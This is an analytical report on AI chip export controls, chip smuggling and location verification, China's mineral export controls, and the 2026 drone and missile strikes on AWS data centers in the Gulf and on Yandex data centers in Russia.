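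China's own production has grown from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei had also obtained some of its processor dies from Taiwan. CSIS estimated in 2025 that intermediaries ordered more than two million from TSMC on Huawei's behalf before TSMC found one in a Huawei product and stopped the deliveries. China's largest contract manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and prints the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and lowers the yield. Memory may now limit production more than processor manufacturing does, and Epoch AI's lowest projection for Huawei assumes that the company cannot buy memory abroad.

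The controls on equipment have probably constrained China more durably than the bans on particular chips, because a smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, but an EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from its manufacturer.

### Smuggled chips

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it reported that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By comparison, one of the largest clusters opened that year, by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 100,000 chips. The range is wide because the figures are based on press reports, sellers' advertisements and court cases, which cover only part of the trade. The estimate also covers only 2024, when Nvidia's output was much smaller than it is now.

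Court cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In December 2025, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the same day, Trump announced that China could buy the H200 legally. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, which would correspond to tens of thousands of chips. According to the indictment, the defendants filled a warehouse with dummy servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones went to China. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of American reporting, mentions this case among several.

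Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). But on December 3, 2026, he testified under oath in the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Huang said the diversion happened after computer makers had built the chips into servers and sold them on. He said the final users were hard to identify, "because obviously they're not my customers," and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

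The hearing also showed that a supplier may keep selling to a customer for months after learning that the customer is under suspicion. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, was diverting them to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

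Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but not how much. Nvidia has commercial reasons to understate the problem, while the senators who want tighter laws have political reasons to exaggerate it. Even the middle estimate for 2024 would mean that China obtained enough unlicensed chips for a large cluster, and that no American agency can locate them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that BIS has so few resources that a crackdown has proved almost impossible. One inexpensive remedy is a whistleblower program for chip smuggling. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create one.

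### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is meant to replace physical inspections with a measurement of where a chip is. Satellite positioning, the obvious method, is unreliable here because its signals hardly reach inside a data center and a smuggler can fake them. The leading proposal measures the delay on a network connection to the chip. Because no message can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

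Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the signature, which the server checks against a public key registered for that chip. Because each challenge is new, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. The server also records how long the exchange takes.

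Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 2,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. In general:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner has declared that the chip is in Malaysia. If the chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in southern China, which is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Even if a smuggler used a radio link, in which signals travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip would put the chip at most 1,500 kilometers away.

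With this method, slow equipment or an indirect cable route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer as long as the key is safe. An answer after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Guangzhou or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection, so a slow answer is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. Taipei is only about 250 kilometers from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would need an answer within 2.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Fuzhou. Servers in several places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance measured from each one.

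Researchers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), but securing it is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can use a computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip running in China. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better tamper protection before governments could rely on the method. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues similarly expect that determined states could get around chips' security features until much more research is done, and that some insecure chips might need replacing.

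A check that a Chinese intelligence agency could defeat might still catch many ordinary smugglers, who have fewer resources than a state. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but it would then stop responding to checks, and its registered owner would have to explain why. Chips already in China when the checks are introduced would avoid them, at least if they never receive the necessary software. A chip that stays in Malaysia passes every check even if a company in Beijing rents it, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

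### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks, and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips (as quoted in TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*).

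The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is weaker because it allows a year and lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move the evidence. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the dummy servers in the March case support the point. If the department chose inspections alone, the law might add little to what exporters already do.

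That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

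The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) listed it and two related bills as likely additions to the Senate's version. On December 3, Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Support in the Senate does not guarantee passage. In October 2025 the Senate passed a requirement that American buyers get chips before Chinese ones (*Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China*, Bloomberg Government, 2025), but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defense bill.

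On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced a similar requirement for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They must use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which lets owners verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and offers it free as open-source software.

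Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, a small share of Nvidia's sales. Because the owner installs and runs the software, it is better for helping an honest company prove its compliance than for investigating a dishonest one. Nvidia can deter dishonesty by refusing further sales, as it did to Megaspeed, but Huang told the Senate that some customers and countries might not accept the software. A law would be stronger mainly because it would cover every American chipmaker and would not depend on how much revenue Nvidia was willing to lose.

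### The dispute over kill switches

When a chip can report its location, people fear that someone could also turn it off. Such a kill switch would extend export controls from future deliveries to chips that a country already owns.

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia's H20 chip back into China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had "backdoors," hidden means of access or control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and it had another possible motive, since the government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But Chinese buyers had reason to worry even without proof, because members of Congress were openly proposing to put tracking into the chips.

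Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in August with a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that no one can build in a weakness that only the good side can use, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it too. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way in. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber also rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can locate or erase after a theft, because the owner chooses and controls those features. He warned that kill switches would damage trust in American technology.

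The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, replies that supporters don't want kill switches either. It quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Action Fund overstates the clause by calling it an explicit ban. The clause prevents the government from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a company from building one or a later Congress from requiring one.

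The advocates have the better case on the technical question. A chip can sign a random number without accepting shutdown commands, so location checks don't require the weakness that Reber describes. Reber's objection does apply to a kill switch. If one key could disable hundreds of thousands of chips, whoever stole it could halt many data centers at once, including American ones, even if the switch was meant to deter China. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for tools that can enforce rules as well as check them, which is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

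Foreign buyers may still not be reassured, because Nvidia writes and regularly updates the low-level software its chips depend on. Buyers therefore already have to trust the company and the government that regulates it, and location checks would make that existing dependence more visible.

### China's controls on minerals

China also controls chokepoints, further back in the supply chain, and has used them with quicker results. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium, used in power electronics and radar, and germanium, used in optical fiber and infrared sensors. It produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. In December 2024, one day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. Prices rose, but some shipments got around the ban, much as they do with American controls.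 Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusual quantities of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

Rare earths proved more effective. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China required licenses to export seven of these elements and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and several European car-parts makers stopped production lines. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve licenses faster and that the United States would lift new restrictions on items such as chip-design software. In July the administration again allowed H20 sales to China, which it had banned on national security grounds, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had included the chip in the magnet deal.

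On October 9, 2025, Beijing went further, adding five more rare earths to its controls and claiming authority over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material, as the American foreign direct product rule does for American technology. It also planned to review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case, which might have affected both ASML and TSMC. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return. China soon suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony as well, but it kept the licensing system of April 2025.

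The Chinese suspensions were due to end on November 10 and November 27, 2026. The American extension to January 10 suggests, but does not prove, that the truce is still in force and that China has extended its side too. A two-month extension after a full year suggests that the two governments had not yet agreed on anything longer.

These controls worked because they met all the conditions for leverage unusually well. New refineries take years to build, and car makers had small stocks of magnets. China also earned little from the exports, so it lost little by stopping them, whereas a ban on selling chips costs Nvidia billions of dollars and gives it a reason to lobby against the ban. But using the controls also slowly reduces China's leverage, because other countries respond by developing other sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American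 rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. After China cut off Japan's supply in 2010, Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90 percent to around 60 percent over about a decade.

### Oversight gained and leverage spent

American chip controls have produced some oversight, mostly outside China. A company that applies for a license has to disclose who will receive the chips, and the November rule extends this to the five countries where BIS sees a high risk. Scher and Thiergart add that if controls keep AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments will have to take part in a later system for monitoring them. But bans also give buyers a reason to hide their chips. Inspectors under any future agreement would have trouble finding the chips already smuggled into China, and the owners would be unlikely to declare them because they would have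 broken American law by obtaining them.

It is harder to say how much leverage the United States has lost by imposing the controls. China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but most Chinese companies preferred to buy from Nvidia. The controls turned those companies into customers for Huawei and its competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He argues that China should be able to buy older American chips. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Nvidia has lost those customers.

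However, demand alone cannot give Huawei the chipmaking machines and memory it lacks. As long as the controls on those hold, China can replace only part of what Nvidia would have sold it. Relaxing the chip bans would not necessarily restore China's dependence on American chips, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and delayed the H200 when Washington offered them. The United States has therefore probably lost much of its leverage from selling chips, some of which it would have lost even without the bans, but will keep most of its leverage from equipment for several more years.

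The United States has so far traded its leverage over chips mainly for minerals and revenue. The agreements of 2025 dealt with magnets, tariffs and a share of Nvidia's sales, and neither the United States nor China publicly asked the other to accept limits on AI or inspections of data centers. Baker and colleagues propose a different exchange, in which verifying how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues more narrowly that if BIS could check where chips are, it could approve more exports with less diversion.

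China seems unlikely to accept that exchange soon. Its regulator summoned Nvidia over a possible tracking feature, and its companies would be unlikely to want chips that send data to American servers. Malaysia and Singapore have more reason to agree, because their data centers depend on American chips and since November the alternative has been to wait for a license.

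## Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged one in Bahrain, all run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described this as probably the first time that anyone had deliberately targeted data centers from the air in a war. In a 2025 deal with the United States, the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. The chips were meant for a separate campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, which was still under construction at the time of the strikes.

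### What the drones damaged

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On the afternoon of March 1, AWS lost part of its service in the UAE. At first it said only that "objects" had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire," according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department shut off the grid power and the generators while it fought the fire. The Stack noted that AWS confirmed the objects were drones only after nearly 36 hours had passed since it first reported trouble.

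AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage in some cases. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* adds details from a Business Insider report. In one UAE building, the water rose to more than an inch and more than a dozen server racks failed. The other UAE building closed after what Business Insider called an indirect impact and a small fire, although AWS counted both buildings as directly struck. The drone in Bahrain landed near the data center without hitting it.

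Customers lost access to the rented computers, file storage and databases that their own services run on. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region stopped working or worked badly. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, found that the effects of the physical damage were local and limited, whereas earlier AWS software failures had disrupted websites around the world.

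AWS confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain later in March, which CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* attributed to drone activity. Iran struck Bahrain again on April 1. Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility without naming the company, and Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

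In July, more than three months after a ceasefire, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles. Amazon did not confirm this, but Bloomberg found damage at data centers in two towns, Zallaq and Askar, in European satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. ICT Business reports that a conflict-monitoring group recorded strikes on Askar on July 18 and 21 and on Zallaq on July 24. The telephone company Batelco runs the Askar site, where AWS keeps some of its equipment.

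### Iran's reasons and its threats

After the March strikes, Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Guards had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to learn its role "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities." The US military does use AWS. Kahn reports that this includes running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for some intelligence work, and that several news organizations said the military had used Claude to identify targets in Iran. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and no public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted any military work. (Whether a military customer makes a commercial data center a lawful target is a question that the war between Russia and Ukraine has raised too.)

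Fars's account of what happened in March deserves some suspicion, because the site it called the chosen target was the only one that the drone missed. A government at war has an obvious motive to claim that a near miss was planned. There is less doubt that the later attacks were deliberate. According to Parameter, the Guards declared 18 American technology companies to be military targets on March 31, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia. The attack on Amazon in Bahrain came the next day.

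The Guards also gave a different reason in April, calling the attack their first action against "espionage" firms and a response to the assassinations of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). They had warned that they would attack American technology companies if the assassinations continued, as Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports. The warning was an attempt to use the threat to the companies as leverage to stop the killings. In July the Guards returned to the argument that Amazon served the American military.

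Once Iran carries out such a threat, it can no longer use it as leverage. AWS's Bahrain region was already out of service by the time of the July strikes, so Amazon had little left there for Iran to threaten. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no new disruption on the company's status page. Iran could still threaten larger sites elsewhere. In April its armed forces had released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a possible target. In October its security chief warned that data centers and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

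No public evidence shows that these threats changed how the United States or Israel fought the war. They have had more effect on insurers and the people planning data centers in the Gulf.

### Why some customers lost their data

AWS divides its data centers into 39 regions, including three in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Each region has at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, physically apart from the other zones, with its own power and network connections. Zones in the same region are within 100 kilometers of each other, so data can pass between them almost instantly. If a zone fails, customers who keep copies in the other zones can carry on, often without noticing.

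This design works well against accidents because accidents in different zones are mostly unrelated. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same month is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

A hundred kilometers between zones is enough to keep a fire or a local power failure from spreading, but an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach them all. In March, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain at nearly the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans, which relied on other zones in the same region. AWS leaves it to customers to keep backups in other regions.

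Customers with a copy of their data in Europe, Asia or the United States could therefore rebuild their systems from it. Within days of the strikes, AWS told everyone in the two regions to do this and to redirect their users' traffic. Customers without such a copy could still copy their data out of the parts of the Gulf regions that were working. In a statement about Bahrain, Amazon said many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. By April 30, the company expected repairs to take several months and had stopped billing in the affected regions.

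On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one particular zone in the UAE or only in the Bahrain region. The loss in Bahrain covered several zones and, in AWS's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Customers in Bahrain could therefore have lost data even if they had followed the usual advice to spread it over several zones.

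The September announcement did not specify which attack caused which losses. The attacks in April and July may have caused as much of the data loss in Bahrain as those in March, in which case customers who left promptly after March avoided the later losses. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* points out that AWS has also not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers were affected.

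Some customers probably had no distant copy of their data because storing everything twice costs more. Others may have been following the law, since some countries require banks or public agencies to keep certain data within their borders. Such rules are meant to protect data from foreign governments, but they can leave it exposed to military attack. AWS reminded customers to consider these requirements when they chose a new region.

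In the same September statement, AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would report on restoring its services "in the coming months" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two zones in the UAE. A month later, the Council on Foreign Relations article still described the replacement as something AWS had committed to do.

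The article also reports that insuring data centers in the region has become more expensive. Property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover, which insurers price according to what they expect to happen next. A full payout would replace the servers, but AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all run data centers in the region, still couldn't credibly promise customers that there won't be more strikes.

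### What a similar strike would do to AI training

The AWS sites provided general cloud services, and nobody has reported that the strikes hit a frontier training run. The strikes are therefore only indirect evidence of how an attack would affect one.

The model itself would be easy to back up. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. The extra data needed to resume training takes up several times as much space, but a fast connection could still send everything to another continent in a few hours. A developer that regularly saved copies abroad would be as well protected as an AWS customer with distant backups.

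Finding other chips to continue on would be much harder. A bank that left the UAE needed only a small part of a data center in Frankfurt or Mumbai. Stargate UAE is designed to draw a gigawatt, and judging by Oracle's site in Abilene, it would hold chips equal to more than a million H100s. A developer that lost it would have to find another gigawatt of AI chips, but only a few sites in the world are that large, and owners rarely leave chips idle. Justin Copie, the head of a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. New chips would have to come through TSMC's fabs and packaging plants, where other customers are already waiting.

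The delay would depend on how much of the developer's capacity stood on the site. Suppose that its total capacity had been growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for the world, and that new chips kept arriving elsewhere as planned. Setting its capacity before the strike at 1 and calling the lost share *f*, it would be back at its old level after *t* years, where:

2.6^*t* − *f* = 1

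A developer that lost a fifth of its chips would need a little over two months to replace them, and one that lost half would need about five. It could also move chips from inference or experiments to the interrupted training run. A strike on one large cluster would therefore set a leading developer back by only months, unless it had put nearly everything in one place or chip production was also failing. The developer would still have fewer chips than it had planned, which would matter in a close race.

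An attack could also stop a cluster without destroying its chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told the Financial Times that a data center could go fully offline if it lost some of its cooling machines. Training could resume after repairs, but the AWS case suggests that repairs might be slow. Business Insider reported early on that only a dozen or so racks had failed in one building, yet the region had not recovered six months later. AWS has not explained how much of that time it spent on repairs and how much it spent waiting until it was safe to work.

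### Redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE originally planned to build five gigawatts of AI data center capacity on a single campus of 26 square kilometers. It began reviewing that plan soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf. Six people familiar with the project described the changes to Reuters, and four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Reuters in The Straits Times, September 11, 2026).

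Officials are considering putting some of the buildings underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, would go inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their electronics. Other likely measures are blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling. Reuters could not find out how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

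Stargate UAE will apparently stay where it is, with some added protection. This first phase is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. Iran's April video included a map of the site, whose location had not been public, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. Being near the base may put the data center closer to good air defenses, but it also puts it closer to a likely target.

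G42, the Emirati AI firm that leads the project, said that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under "continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI, a partner in Stargate, reported "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities." Neither company denied the redesign. G42's statements are consistent with the Reuters account if the first phase continues and only later phases change.

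Spreading the campus over five sites of equal size would limit what one successful strike could destroy to a fifth of the total. It would not protect the sites from a long campaign. AWS had already spread its zones out, and Iran hit several of them. Five sites also need five sets of air defenses, or a thinner defense at each. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, but only with very fast links between them, which would become targets too. (Smaller and partly buried sites would also be harder for an inspector to find.)

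Burying the servers protects them from blast and fire, but the power lines and most of the cooling equipment have to stay in the open. Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a one-gigawatt cluster has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. The mountains of Ras Al Khaimah, one of the areas under consideration, are also closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

Air defense offers partial protection. The UAE had shot down more than 2,200 drones and some 550 ballistic missiles by May 10, but drones had reached the AWS sites on the second day of the war. Brookings doubts that any of these measures would reliably stop a sustained attack by large numbers of cheap drones, or keep the surrounding power grid running. They seem more likely to make an attack more expensive and less damaging than to prevent it. That may be enough for a developer with copies of its model elsewhere.

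### Should frontier data centers be built abroad?

A Brookings paper published in August, with funding from Google's charitable arm, groups the dangers of building data centers abroad under security, jurisdiction, dependency and physical exposure. Security covers sabotage and the theft of model weights. Jurisdiction matters because local law may let the host government demand data or changes to how the site operates, which Brookings notes can cause trouble even with close allies. Dependency could give the host leverage and might oblige the United States to defend the buildings. Physical exposure, which includes attacks like the strikes in the Gulf, is the only one of the four dangers that no contract with the host can remove.

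Brookings does not conclude that American companies should keep their data centers in the United States. In parts of the country, large data centers wait years for a grid connection, and some counties and states have blocked construction or are trying to. Gulf governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and a lot of money. According to Kahn, President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. Amazon has committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June 2026 said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf.

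There is also a diplomatic argument for selling the chips. The UAE limited its dealings with China to get American chips, and it might not have done so if Washington had refused to sell. Because the campus will keep needing new chips, the United States can keep asking for something in return, including some oversight of what runs there. For now, though, the UAE can't easily buy elsewhere, because Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. That weakens the argument, and it means the United States could probably demand stricter terms than it has.

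The war has weakened the Gulf's main selling point, safety. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called it an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as havens. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the region is likely to remain risky for data centers long after the war. Cheap energy may not make up for this, because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost compared with its chips, which an attack could destroy.

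Still, the choice depends on the workload. Brookings asks which workloads belong in which countries, and AWS customers' experience suggests part of an answer. Running finished models in the Gulf for people who live there is a modest risk, because another region can take over if the site fails. A developer takes a much larger risk by putting a large share of its training chips within range of Iranian drones, because it can't keep a spare set.

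It is unclear how much of the Abu Dhabi project would serve local users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the project's first gigawatt would be enough to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced models. If he is right, most of the remaining four gigawatts would serve customers abroad or train models, and much of that work could be done in a safer country.

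## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers

In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers, as Iran had attacked Amazon's in the Gulf that March. Ukrainian drones shut down two of the six large data centers run by Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company, and damaged a third. The three sites held Yandex's AI supercomputers as well as its ordinary servers, which makes the strikes the closest case so far to an attack on a country's AI development.

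### From the "digital detox" to the Yandex strikes

Russia struck first. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, which dated the increase in attacks on data centers and telecommunications to mid-September. The institute thought the Kremlin wanted to weaken Ukraine's economy after battlefield setbacks.

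On September 25 Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that contained a Datagroup data center. The company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit another office building, which contained a Cosmonova data center. That data center had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. According to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026), the attacks cut off the internet for 100,000 households.

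Russia's Defense Ministry justified the attacks by saying that these sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's military (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026)). On September 27 the ministry named sites belonging to Omega Telecom and the phone company Kyivstar. It said they had supplied internet service to the military and that the strikes had forced soldiers into a "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). By October 8, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies.

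Ukraine then struck four Russian sites in a week.

| Date | Site | Owner | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire; stopped completely |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| October 11 | Near Vladimir | Yandex | Stopped completely |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | No disruption to services, according to the bank |

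After the first of these strikes, President Volodymyr Zelensky said, "We hit back," and added that he could not give all the details (Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026)).

### Why three strikes disrupted so much

Yandex runs search, email, payments, taxis and food delivery for much of Russia, and more than 50,000 businesses use its cloud. Meduza (2026) found that the outages also disrupted news sites, the website of St. Petersburg's airport and monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money, though the company said the funds were safe. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia had similar problems.

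Foreign governments depend on Yandex too. The Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) at Aalto University in Finland examined the public records that show where an organization's email goes. Its *Data centre warfare* (2026) estimates that in 2025 about 11 percent of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan and 7 percent in Kazakhstan used Yandex for email.

Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data center. It regularly shut one of the six as a drill and moved the work to the others, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the six sites are equally large, the share of total capacity that the company can use and still survive the loss of *k* sites is:

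(6 − *k*) ÷ 6

To keep all its work running after losing one site, a company can fill its sites to at most 83 percent of capacity. The limit is 67 percent for losing two sites and 50 percent for losing three. A company that filled its sites to 83 percent could not run a fifth of its work after losing two of them, or two fifths after losing three. It is unclear how full Yandex's sites were, but its cloud service went into emergency mode after the third strike, and the company advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

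Government policy had made this concentration worse. Russian law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside the country, and sanctions have made foreign services hard to use, so Yandex and a few other firms had a captive market. DIESL calls Yandex's data centers "large single points of failure." Much of Russia's 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity mines cryptocurrency and cannot run a bank's or a ministry's software. Ukraine's government, by contrast, moved core systems to American cloud companies in the first months of the 2022 invasion, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same.

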